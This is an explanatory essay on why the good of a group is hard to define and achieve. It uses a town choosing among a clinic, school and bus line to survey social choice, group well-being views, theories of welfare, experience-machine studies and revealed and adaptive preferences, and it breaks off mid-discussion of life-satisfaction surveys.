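# Why it is hard to determine and achieve what is good for a group

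## What the good of a group is, and the tasks involved in serving it

The good of a group, or group well-being, is how well things go for a family, a town, a country or humanity as a whole. Parents, councils, charities and governments try to promote it, and most of them find it hard. Some of the difficulty is practical, since projects fail. But people also disagree about what is worth having, and what helps one member often harms another. Ethics, welfare economics and social choice theory all deal with these problems. Welfare economics judges policies by how well off they leave people, and social choice theory studies rules for combining many people's rankings into one.

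A person's well-being, or welfare, is how well their life goes for them. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasant experiences, getting what one wants, or goods such as health and knowledge. A conception of the good is broader. It is a person's or group's view of what is worth having, doing or being. The term "group well-being" leaves open whether a group's well-being is anything more than the well-being of its members.

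### A town with money for one project

Imagine a town of 900 residents that can afford one project: a clinic, a school or a bus line. The residents fall into three equal groups, which rank the projects as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (300 residents) | clinic | school | bus line |
| B (300 residents) | school | bus line | clinic |
| C (300 residents) | bus line | clinic | school |

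Anyone who wants to do what is good for this town faces five tasks.

1. Identify the good. Somebody has to say what a clinic or a school is for: longer lives, pleasanter ones, lives in which people get more of what they want, or something else.
2. Handle its several dimensions. The clinic mainly brings health, the school knowledge, the bus line access to jobs and friends. Even a resident who thinks only of herself has to weigh these against one another.
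3. Settle trade-offs. Whichever project the town picks, 300 people get their last choice.
4. Find means that work. A clinic needs a doctor who will move there, and a bus line needs to run when people travel.
5. Let the conception of the good improve. Residents may later see that they had overlooked something, and the town needs some way to notice this and act on it.

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Residents who agree that health matters most can still build a clinic that no doctor will staff. A planner may forecast exactly how much time the bus line would save group C and still not know whether that time outweighs the treatment that group A goes without. A town might get all of this right for the present generation and then write its answer into a charter that nobody can amend. The town also can't just finish the tasks in order. Residents might learn from a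 trial bus service that isolated people lacked company, not transport, and then have to start the tasks again.

The table contains only ordinal information, which ranks the options by how good they are for someone but doesn't show how much better one is than another. Cardinal information adds the size of the differences. Suppose a resident of A would gain 5 units of well-being from the clinic, 4 from the school and 0 from the bus line; a resident of B would gain 0, 6 and 1; and a resident of C would gain 2, 1 and 3. Adding up one resident from each group gives the school 11, the clinic 7 and the bus line 4. If A's gains were instead 9, 1 and 0 and B's were 0, 2 and 1, every ranking would stay the same, but the clinic would have 11 and the school and the bus line 4 each. The town therefore cannot work out from rankings alone which project does the most good in total. Adding up gains also requires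 interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person is better off or gains more than another, because the sums treat a unit for a resident of A as equal to a unit for a resident of B.

According to the widely used Pareto principle, an option is better for the group if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Applying it does not require measuring how much each person gains or loses, or comparing those amounts between people. By this principle, the town should not leave the money in the bank, provided that each project would help somebody and hurt nobody. But the principle does not help the town choose among the three projects, because for any two in the table, at least one group prefers the first and another prefers the second.

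### Four views of group well-being

A social welfare function is a rule that turns information about the members' welfare or rankings into a ranking for the group. Economists who use one tend to presume that a society's welfare is some function of its members' welfare. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, treats this as one of four possible positions. On this reductive view, anyone who knows how well off each member is can calculate how well off the group is. On a partial view, the members' well-being is only part of the group's well-being, along with other things such as success in the group's mission. Two groups can then be equally well off even if one has happier members and the other has achieved more. On an independent view, the members' well-being is not part of the group's well-being. Eliminativists deny that groups have any well-being and hold that statements about it are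 shorthand for statements about people.

On the independent view, a group's good does not consist, even partly, in the good of its members. This is easy to confuse with the plainly false claim that harm to the members cannot harm the group. Suppose a manufacturing firm is better off the more widgets it makes, and nothing else matters to its good. A plague will still hurt both the workers and the firm, because sick workers make fewer widgets, but the workers' good only affects the firm's good and is not part of it. Wiland finds this view believable for a profit-seeking corporation. Eliminativism looks better for a crowd waiting outside a shop, since each person could be better or worse off, but it is hard to see what else could go well or badly for the crowd. Wiland expects different views to hold for different kinds of group.

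The simplest reductive view adds up the members' well-being. Ben Bradley, whose book *Well-Being* (2015) Wiland discusses, objects that a billion people with superb lives would then be worse off as a group than some far larger number whose lives are barely good. This objection concerns options that change how many people exist. Within a fixed population of 900, the total and the average always rank projects alike. Averaging avoids the problem of size, but one very fortunate member can raise the average of a mostly unhappy group. Bradley compares 100 moderately well-off people with a group of 99 unhappy people plus the extremely fortunate George. If the first hundred are at 50 each, the 99 at 10 and George at 5,000, the averages are 50 and 59.9, yet few would conclude that George's group is better off. Bradley still concludes that the average is the most plausible measure of those he considers,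 and he rejects the median. One reason against the median, given by Rice (2025) in *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species*, is that a disease could ruin the lives of the weakest fifth of all chimpanzees while hardly affecting the chimpanzee in the middle.

Wiland infers from these cases that a group's well-being depends on other factors too. This doesn't follow if the "other factors" must lie outside the members' lives. George's case counts against totals as much as against averages, since both groups have 100 members. Both measures ignore how well-being is distributed. A function that gives extra weight to the badly off would rank George's group lower and still depend only on the members' well-being.

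*Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (Takahashi, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to reduction. A company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. All its employees and stockholders are better off, but people may be right to say this is bad for the company, which is losing assets. If so, a group's well-being doesn't always rise when every member's does. A reductionist can reply that "bad for the company" means bad for the people who will depend on it later, and for many firms that seems to cover most of what anyone cares about.

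Other accounts describe what the group's own good would be. Beverley and Hurley (2025), in *How Group Lives Go Well*, judge a group by how well it performs its function, as we might judge a heart by how well it pumps. This is close to Wiland's independent view. They want to count what people like Jessica contribute to the life of a group, even when their own welfare is low. Jessica was an early campaigner for women's rights who suffered, saw no success and died before later activists built on her work. The problem with judging groups by function is that functions can be bad. Beverley and Hurley discuss a literacy charity that turns to laundering money. If only performance mattered, the charity would flourish by laundering money efficiently. Patterson (2025), in *The Good Life & Group Agents*, says the good of an organised group lies in its capacity to realise, through autonomous action, the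 identity contained in its narrative about itself.

Eliminativists object to all such accounts on the grounds that only beings capable of conscious experience have well-being, and groups are not conscious. Takahashi grants that groups are not conscious but disputes that well-being requires the capacity for consciousness. On most theories, well-being does not depend only on experience. If satisfied desires make a life go better, and a firm or a state can have aims of its own, then its satisfied aims should count too. Takahashi also offers a counterexample in which Ian lives 75 years but is conscious for only three stretches of five years, with no capacity for consciousness in between. We can still judge how good his life as a whole was for him. Takahashi therefore proposes a weaker requirement, which groups of people meet, that an entity must have either the capacity for consciousness or a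 part that has well-being. The argument is weakest in moving from Ian to groups, because Ian was conscious at times and a firm never is.

Rice suggests avoiding the dispute by distinguishing two meanings of "the well-being of France". The phrase can refer to the well-being of France as an entity over and above its people, or to that of the French people taken together and considered as part of France. The second meaning does not require that something without consciousness can have well-being. It also differs from the sum of individual well-being, because a windfall that one French person receives from outside French society may add nothing to the well-being of France in this sense.

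### Whether members fare better because the group does

Wiland also asks whether a member's good can depend on the group's. Top-down dependence holds when a member is better off simply because the group is. This requires more than Pat enjoying her department's success or having wanted it, since in those cases her own pleasure or satisfied desire makes her better off. The department matters only as the object of her concern, as Pluto would if she cared whether astronomers call it a planet.

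To isolate the stronger claim, Wiland describes a cross-country race in which each team has seven runners and only the five fastest count. Arkansas beats BYU. The two teams' sixth runners finish in the same time, which does not affect the result. BYU's sixth runner grew up in Arkansas, and she wanted Arkansas to win and enjoys the win as much as Arkansas's sixth runner does. The two women therefore match in achievement, pleasure and desire. Wiland finds it at least plausible that the Arkansas runner has gained something the BYU runner has not, and attributes the gain to her team's success.

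One can share that intuition without accepting the conclusion. Wiland notes that if playing baseball were good for people, their good would depend on there being teams, but not on how well off the teams were. Similarly, a share in a national title could be good for the Arkansas runner even if teams have no well-being. The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects more broadly that a person's welfare would be alien to her if it depended on what other people or groups are like. Wiland answers that a group of which one says "we" is not alien in that way. A department's success may benefit only those members who care about it, but their caring could be a condition of the benefit without being its source. In the same way, an espresso machine is good for its owner only if nobody is torturing the owner, but the absence of torture is not what makes the machine good to have.

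Wiland uses arithmetic to show that benefits do not multiply without end when a group's well-being and its members' well-being depend on each other. Suppose a scholar makes a discovery, her department gains because she did, and she gains again because it did. She starts at 50 and the department at 500. Each of its five members accounts for 10 percent of the department's well-being, and the department accounts for 10 percent of hers. The discovery lifts her by 20 percent, to 60. That lifts the department by 2 percent, to 510, which in turn lifts her by about 0.2 percent. Each further round of gains is a hundredth the size of the last, so she settles near 60.1 and the department near 510.1. The calculation leaves out the other four members, who also gain when the department does. When they are included, a twentieth of each departmental gain comes back to the department, which still levels off,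 near 510.5.

Wiland thinks two-way dependence is most likely in groups that exist to look after their members and that the members identify with, such as families and unions. The two later papers closest to Wiland's don't test this idea directly, since Rice sets the top-down question aside and Takahashi defends only the prior claim that groups have well-being. Top-down dependence requires that claim, so for now it is open to challenge from every argument for eliminativism, as well as from doubts about the runners.

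### The common good

Another tradition bases the good of a group on what its members owe one another, not on how much well-being they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, the common good consists of the facilities that members of a community owe it to one another to maintain, and the shared interests those facilities serve. Standard examples of such facilities are roads, courts, clean air and civil liberties. A family's home is also one, because family members owe it to each other to look after their shelter and safety.

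A welfare total is a standard that applies to everyone alike, whatever their relationships. Even a version that favours the worst off could require a parent to harm her own child to give a slightly larger benefit to the worst-off person in the world. The common good exists only within a relationship, and it concerns people's reasons as well as their results. If high salaries and close supervision got every judge and legislator to do the job well, but none of them cared about the rule of law, philosophers in this tradition would think something had gone wrong. Someone who judges only by outcomes has no reason to agree, but may still want citizens to care about public affairs because this has the best results overall, as John Stuart Mill did.

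The common good also differs from what economists call public goods. One person can enjoy a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude anyone from it, which invites free-riding. The common good can also include things that are not a net benefit to every member. Thakkar (2022), in the draft paper *Working for the Common Good*, points out that few facilities benefit everyone once their costs are counted. A national opera is a net loss to people who dislike opera, and the enforcement of contracts does more for the rich than for the poor. Thakkar proposes that the common good consists of whatever people have reason to endorse in their role as members of an association with a purpose.

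Theorists disagree about what a group's members should do with their competing interests. On a communal conception, members should set them aside. Citizens debating trade rules should ask what serves national security or a productive economy, not what suits their own industry, just as a family whose house is on fire should save the house regardless of whose bedroom the water reaches first. On a distributive conception, members keep these interests in view and use a principle of fair division to decide how shared facilities should serve them. John Rawls's difference principle, for example, permits inequalities only where they improve the prospects of the least advantaged group as much as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls preferred to argue from common interests as far as he could and to use the difference principle mainly where they could not settle the matter.

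The town may be such a case. If groups A, B and C think only as residents, they can agree that they all have an interest in health, education and transport. Each of the three projects serves one of those interests. Unless the residents can also agree on which is most urgent, the communal approach doesn't settle which project to choose, and they have to ask how each group would fare.

### Who belongs to the group

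The choice may also affect people other than the 900 residents, who have so far been treated as the whole group. Suppose 400 people from a neighbouring village would ride the bus to work, and children not yet born would attend the school. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives a harsher example. A government can hold a nuclear test in the Nevada desert, where the fallout would kill Americans, or at the border, where the wind would carry it to Mexico. American voters choose the border. If existing citizenship settles whose votes matter, nothing is wrong with the procedure. The question of who counts also arises for animals. Wiland considers only groups made up entirely of people, which excludes even a household with a dog. Rice, however, argues that an animal species can have a common good, distinct from both the survival of the species and the total welfare of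 the animals.

A vote cannot by itself settle who counts, because someone must first decide who may vote. Suppose the town's residents vote 500 to 400 against counting the villagers. If the 400 villagers had also voted, all in favour, the result would have been 800 to 500 for counting them. Each electorate confirms its own membership, and neither result shows which electorate was the right one. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes the resulting regress, in which a second body could settle the membership of the first, but something must then settle the membership of the second.

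A principle might settle who should have a say in a decision, which a vote cannot. The all-affected principle gives some influence to everyone whose interests the decision affects. Arrhenius defends it as an ideal for judging procedures, but concedes that nobody could assemble a new electorate for every decision. Miller objects that it includes too many people. A hiring decision affects every candidate, but candidates should not sit on the selection committee. The all-subjected principle instead gives a say to those who must obey the decision. This is sometimes too narrow, since a residents' association that plants trees binds nobody but should still hear from the neighbours. The principle also takes for granted which territory and issues the decision-making body controls, which may be the very things in dispute. Miller would choose units in which people are likely to treat one another as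 political equals and feel some solidarity.

The all-affected principle has its own difficulty in the town. The villagers gain from the bus line, but whether the decision affects them depends on whether the bus line is on the list of projects, and somebody had to draw up that list. Counting everyone whom any possible project might affect would avoid this, but it would include almost anybody. Separating having a vote from having one's interests count makes part of the problem easier. Miller holds that people outside a group can generally demand that it give their interests due consideration, which is less than a right to take part in the decision. Future people and animals cannot vote. Whether their good should count is a moral question, and the residents can answer it wrongly even if they all agree.

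## What makes a person's life go well

A town that has settled whose good counts still has to work out what would benefit those people. Some things, such as money or regular exercise, are good only because of what they lead to. Philosophers of well-being ask instead what is good for a person in itself. In *Welfare*, Heathwood (2010) separates this question from what makes someone morally good, since wicked people sometimes prosper and decent people sometimes suffer.

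Theories of what makes a person's life go well fall into three main groups. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

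The answer affects which project would be best for Vera, a resident of group C. She has a painful back condition that the clinic could treat. She most wants to keep singing in a choir in the next town, even if the pain continues, and she can't get there without the bus. She left school at eleven, and evening classes at the new school would give her an education she has never felt the lack of. Suppose treatment would improve her balance of pleasure over pain more than the choir would. A hedonist would then recommend the clinic, and a desire theorist would recommend the bus line. An objective list theorist who gives knowledge great weight would recommend the school, which is her last choice. The three could agree on every forecast of the projects' effects and still disagree about which project is best for her. Assigning the units of well-being in the opening example required assuming some answer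 to this dispute.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

On the simplest version of hedonism, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on its intensity and duration, and a life is as good as its total pleasure minus its total pain. The theory is appealing largely because it explains the value of many things in one way. On this view, friendship and knowledge are good for most people because most people enjoy them, and they don't benefit the rare person who doesn't. The theory also puts all goods on one scale, in principle.

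Bentham and Mill believed that people desire only their own pleasure for its own sake, and inferred that only their own pleasure is good for them in itself. This assumes that whatever people desire for its own sake is good for them. Heathwood points out that the assumption favours desire theories. A woman who wants to climb the world's highest peaks, and would gladly give up pleasure to do it, seems to do well to the extent that she climbs them.

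The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give its users any experiences they like. A user would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. If only pleasure matters to her well-being, she should plug in for life. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers concluded that hedonism is false.

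In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked first-year students to choose between the experience machine and reality, and 66 of 79 chose reality. Felipe De Brigard had reversed the question in 2010, telling students that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tried further versions on people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs.

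| Experiment | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers: Nozick's question | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard: already inside, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard: already inside, real life is in a maximum-security prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard: already inside, real life is a millionaire artist's in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers: advice to a stranger who has spent half his life inside | about 80 | 55% |
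| Rowland: the same, but both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers: revised question about oneself | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers: the same, but family and friends have entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The prison case is poor evidence for this, because anybody might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco case is better evidence, since half the students turned down a real life of wealth and success. But leaving the machine also meant losing everyone they knew, and each group had only 24 members.

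Weijers's versions of Nozick's question allow a rough estimate of how much status quo bias matters. Removing distractions from the question raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger, Boris, added 12 points, and saying that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12. Only this last change directly removes the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the total shift. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused Nozick's original offer had ignored its terms, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

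In Weijers's later study, the share of people who would enter the machine rose from 42 to 68 percent when their family and friends had gone into machines of their own. Some people who reject the machine may therefore care less about reality itself than about the real people in it. This is still a problem for hedonism, because a hedonist has to say that a simulated friend is as good for someone as a real one if the experience is just as pleasant.

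Rowland objects that Boris could expect far more pleasure in the machine, so someone could recommend it to him and still believe that reality has value of its own. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. But Rowland had also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The result is still weaker than it looks, because Boris would give up no happiness by living in reality. Someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters therefore has a reason to pick the real life in case she is wrong.

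The experiments undermine the claim that almost everyone would refuse the machine, but they do not show that people value only pleasure. The results fit the view that pleasure matters a great deal and contact with reality matters too. Even if most people prefer reality, that does not prove that reality is good for them. A hedonist's best reply is that something else explains the preference. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible explanation. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral concerns influence the preference, since only a real life can do good for others.

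### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists count a desire as satisfied when the thing desired comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. The main argument for these theories is that a person's good should have some connection to what she cares about. Desire theories also explain why the experience machine would be bad for most people, who want real friends and real achievements. Economists like these theories partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings.

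People sometimes want things because they are misinformed. In Heathwood's example, someone wants to drink what is in a glass because he believes it is water, but it is sulphuric acid, so getting what he wants would be bad for him. The usual remedy is to count only idealised desires, which are those the person would have if he knew the relevant facts, appreciated them vividly and thought clearly. But a perfectly informed version of someone might love caviar and experimental music that the actual person hates. A fully informed Vera might want the evening classes, though the actual Vera would find them boring. Some desire theorists therefore ask what the informed self would want for the actual self, given her present tastes. This helps with differences in taste, but Heathwood raises the suspicion that such theorists decide which desires are ideal by first deciding which things are worth having.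 If they do, they have adopted an objective list theory.

Other desires are too remote from a person's life for their satisfaction to improve it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes someone who meets a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and wants him to recover. They never meet again, and when the stranger recovers much later, the person who met him never hears of it. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, the recovery improved the life of the person who wanted it, which is hard to believe.

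Desire theorists could count only desires about a person's own life. Heathwood replies that a Red Sox fan's life goes better when the team wins the World Series, though the fan's desire is about the team. Desire theorists could instead count only a person's aims. This excludes the stranger's recovery, which the person wanted but wasn't trying to bring about. But it also excludes the team's win, which the fan isn't trying to bring about either, and it has trouble explaining why pain is bad for people when it doesn't obstruct their aims. Any restriction that excludes the stranger's recovery seems to exclude something that matters too.

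Judging how well a person's life goes by adding up their satisfied desires can give implausible results, even if we count only desires about their own life. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) discusses Parfit's case of an addictive drug that brings no pleasure. The addict wakes each morning with a very strong desire for the drug and always has a supply. Each satisfied desire adds to her total, yet few people would want to become addicted. One response is to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the life satisfaction theories popular among social scientists amount to this kind of desire theory.

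### Objective lists and hybrids

An objective list can avoid these difficulties because it does not make a thing's value depend on whether a person wants it. Drinking acid is bad for a person whatever he believes, and satisfying a craving does not by itself make his life better. Lists also fit the judgement that people who have learned to want very little, because they never had a chance of more, still seem to be missing something. A typical list includes happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom, creative activity and the respect of others.

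The hardest case for objective list theorists is a person who has no interest in the items on the list. Heathwood describes a carpenter who finds intellectual work hollow and enjoys his trade and playing softball. It is hard to believe that studying organic chemistry for its own sake would make his life better if he got nothing out of it, and no one would try to reward him with a chemistry course. Cases like this lead to the complaint that objective lists are paternalistic. List theorists can partly answer it by saying that chemistry could be good for the carpenter without anyone having the right to make him study it, and that freedom is usually on the list too. But this reply only addresses how others may treat him. List theorists must still claim that he would gain from the course, which many people find incredible.

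Critics also ask why these items belong on the list and others don't. Perfectionists answer that the goods are those that develop capacities essential to or distinctive of human beings. Other list theorists hold that several goods are basic and that nothing further explains why they are good. This is a less serious problem for them because hedonists also have to stop explaining somewhere, and they stop at pleasure. But because list theorists accept several goods, they also have to say how much knowledge is worth how much freedom, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about this.

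Hybrid theorists require both an objective and a subjective element. On one version, a person benefits when she enjoys or cares about something that is worth enjoying or caring about. The carpenter gains nothing from chemistry he finds hollow, and a person gains nothing from delighting in cruelty. The evening classes would benefit Vera only if she came to care about them, while the choir already benefits her. Hybrid theorists still have to defend a list of worthwhile things. This version also has difficulty explaining why simple comforts are good. Relief from back pain seems good for Vera even if the absence of pain is neither a great achievement nor something she is devoted to.

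In Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, objective list theories had more support than either hedonism or desire theories. Professional opinion is weak evidence here, partly because textbooks long presented the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, philosophers broke the rules of this thought experiment about as often as other people did.

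### Doubts about "good for"

Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, rejects an evaluative notion of "good for" that all these theories appear to share. This notion cannot be reduced to either of two other uses of the phrase. Everyday talk of what is good for someone often just describes an effect. For example, "The tax cut was good for the rich" may mean only that they got more money. In other uses, the phrase means that something is simply good and occurs in a person's life.

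He argues that the concept of "good for" is redundant. Suppose someone reasons that people should promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. She concludes that people should promote only pleasure. She could have reached the same conclusion by replacing the last two premises with the claim that only pleasure is simply good.

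If Hurka is right, the town can still debate the three theories as accounts of which states of people's lives are simply good. But list theorists would be in a stronger position. The objection about the carpenter relies on the idea that something benefits him only if it connects with what he cares about, and Heathwood accepts that something can be good impersonally without that connection. Defenders of well-being can reply that they need the notion to make sense of rewards, envy and self-interest, since putting something valuable into the carpenter's life is not enough to reward him. Hurka could answer that a reward only has to be something the carpenter wants or enjoys, which we can describe without any evaluation.

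### Letting each member decide

A town that lets residents define their own good takes a side in this dispute. If Vera says that the choir matters most in her life, and the town concludes that the bus line is best for her, it is treating her verdict on her life as the measure of how well it goes. This is roughly what a global desire theorist believes. Plant argues that only life satisfaction or global desire theories let individuals decide what makes their lives go well. A hedonist thinks Vera can be wrong about her own good because she can underestimate what years of pain will do to her, and a list theorist thinks she can be wrong about the value of an education.

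A hedonist or a list theorist might still let Vera choose. The hedonist may think that people usually predict their own pleasures better than officials do, and the list theorist may count running one's own life among the goods. Either reason for deferring to her can be too weak, for instance when good evidence shows that people in her position regret refusing treatment. The town might also defer out of respect, believing that it has no right to overrule her. That view is about who has authority over her life. The council would still need to estimate how much she would gain from each project to compare her gains with other people's.

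Deferring to Vera is also complicated, because her verdict may change with her mood or after a conversation with a doctor. The town has to choose between her present opinion and the one she would hold if she knew more, which raises the problem of idealised desires again.

### What would make one answer correct

Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about what it would take for any of these theories to be right. Realists think there is a fact about what makes lives go well, so the whole town could agree that pleasure is the only good and still be wrong. Some realists think it is a natural fact, which the sciences could help to discover. Others compare it to a basic truth of mathematics, known through reflection and argument if at all. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured moral realism.

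Anti-realists give several accounts of what it means to call a theory of well-being correct. Error theorists say that people who claim something is good are trying to describe facts that don't exist, so no theory of well-being is true. Expressivists say that someone who calls a theory correct is expressing a commitment to it, such as a settled intention to treat pleasure as what counts. They can still criticise a person's commitments as confused or ill-informed. Constructivists say that the correct theory is the one people would accept after suitable reflection, so finding it involves asking whether reflection would lead people to agree.

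Someone can be both a realist and a desire theorist. On this view, what is good for Vera depends on what she wants, but the principle that people benefit from getting what they want is true whatever anyone thinks of it. An anti-realist can likewise defend an objective list, because she can value knowledge even for people who don't care about it. The council therefore can't infer from anti-realism that Vera's own opinion settles what is good for her.

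## Learning what is good for people from their choices and reports

A council that has settled on a theory of well-being still needs facts about its residents. It can look at what they choose or ask them how their lives are going. Desire theorists have reason to start with choices, since people usually choose what they want most, while hedonists have more reason to ask people how they feel. The council needs further assumptions to infer from either source how well off anyone is.

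### Revealed preference

Economists who rely on revealed preference infer what people want from what they chose and what else they could have chosen. If Vera can afford a bus pass or a gym membership but not both, and she buys the pass, they infer that she prefers the pass. This requires her choices to be consistent, so if she picks the pass when the membership is available, she should not pick the membership on another occasion when the pass is available. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person's choices from every possible set of options satisfy it, a single ranking can explain them all.

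Choices between gambles add some cardinal information. Suppose Vera would be just as content with the clinic for certain as with a coin toss between the bus line and the school. The clinic then lies halfway between the other two on the utility scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. Economists disagree about whether this scale measures the size of her gains or partly reflects her attitude to risk. Either way, her scale has no unit in common with anyone else's, so it cannot be used to compare her gains with other people's.

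Knowing what people prefer is not enough to establish what is good for them, because people often choose for reasons other than their own good. A father who gives up his holiday to pay for his daughter's lessons may prefer to do so and still be worse off. People also misjudge what will be good for them. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility*, argue that people put too much effort into gaining income and status and spend too little time on family, friends and hobbies, partly because they forget how quickly they get used to things. Their evidence combines commuting decisions with reported well-being, so it shows that the choices were mistaken only if the reports are accurate.

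Framing and defaults can also change what people choose. More patients may accept an operation when the surgeon says that 90 in 100 survive it than when the surgeon says that 10 in 100 die. The facts are the same in both cases, so no single ranking of the options explains both decisions.

### Using choices that conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way to draw conclusions from choices even when some conflict. Roughly, they count one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

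Suppose the town offers residents a yearly bus pass for a fee. If the town enrols everyone automatically, 80 percent keep the pass. If residents have to apply, 30 percent do. Assume that everyone who would apply would also keep the pass if enrolled automatically. Then 30 percent of residents choose the pass under both arrangements, so the rule ranks having it above not having it for them. Another 20 percent refuse it under both, so the rule ranks not having it above having it for them. The remaining 50 percent have the pass only if they are enrolled automatically, so the rule does not rank the two options for them.

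The rule cannot rank the clinic above the school, the school above the bus line and the bus line above the clinic for the same person. If it did, she could not pick any of the three when all were available, because each would be worse than another, and the rule ranks an option as worse only if she never picks it when the better one is available. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any criterion that ranks more pairs of options will sometimes overrule a person's choices.

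The rule leaves many options unranked, often where guidance would be most useful. The council has to choose some default for the bus pass, but the rule doesn't rank the options for the half of the residents whom the default affects. Gathering more evidence can also reduce the number of rankings, because a single absent-minded choice is enough to remove one. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, such as ignoring choices that people made while misunderstanding the options. This restores some rankings, but somebody has to decide which choices to ignore, and the choices alone don't settle that.

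Bernheim prefers to define welfare directly by choice because he sees serious conceptual difficulties both in inferring well-being from choices and in measuring it. A hedonist would object that a person may choose the more miserable of two jobs no matter which is the default or how they are described, and this definition would then rank that job higher for her.

A record of choices also leaves out people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values such as health, beauty and honesty, so designers of AI systems should not treat preferences as basic. Without knowing why someone ranks options as they do, we can't reliably predict how they would judge new ones. For instance, if Vera wants the bus line only to get to her choir, she won't need it if the choir moves to her town.

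### Preferences that adapt to a lack of options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they unknowingly scale down their wants to fit what they can get. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want less, and from finding out through experience what one likes. Someone who prefers the country after trying both it and the city will probably still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, but someone who had merely resigned herself to the country may change her mind.

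Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for decades. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them to the better work of moulding bricks. Jayamma did not protest, and seemed to accept this as the way things were. Her choices suggest that she preferred the job to her alternatives, but they do not show that the arrangement was good for her. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not help here, because her choices may have been consistent.

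People's reports can also adapt to their circumstances. Amartya Sen cited a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although Sen considered widows the more deprived group. Sen and Martha Nussbaum conclude that we should judge how people are doing partly by what they are able to do and be, regardless of what they have come to expect.

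Critics reply that discounting such preferences insults the people who hold them. In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear veils in public. They complained about the restrictions, but they also valued the standing that veiling gave them and knew the consequences of refusing. Narayan thinks it is wrong to treat them as dupes. Elizabeth Barnes raised a related objection in 2009 about disabled people who say that their lives go well. Anyone who dismisses their reports as adaptation seems to have already assumed that disability makes life worse.

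The reply is convincing when people see their situation clearly and make the best of it. Jayamma may have known that her pay was unfair and expected to lose her job if she complained. In that case her preferences had not adapted, and she lacked options. Her choices look the same whether or not her preferences had adapted, so an observer would have to ask her why she accepted the work, or see what she did when a moulding job became available. Offering her the job does not overrule her, since she can turn it down. But if she did, an observer still could not be sure whether she disliked the work or had long since stopped thinking of it as something for women.

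### Life-satisfaction questions

Researchers who want to measure well-being often ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then compare average answers between groups, or estimate how much the answers change with income, health or employment. Suppose people without back pain score 0.6 points higher than otherwise similar people who have it, and an extra 1,000 dollars of income a year is associated with a score 0.1 points higher. An analyst might divide 0.6 by 0.1 and value relief from back pain at 6,000 dollars a year. This method is useful for valuing things that nobody can buy, such as quieter streets. But it assumes that the answers measure well-being, that each step on the scale represents the same change in well-being, and that people use the numbers in roughly the same way.

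If people want to be satisfied with their lives above all else, their choices should match what they expect to satisfy them most. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), surveying 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. The study used 13 hypothetical choices, such as one between a job paying $80,000 a year with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with only 6. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Others answered only one of these questions, which let the researchers check whether asking both had encouraged matching answers.

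The two answers matched 83 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied a good deal. The figures for students below exclude those who expected no difference in happiness.

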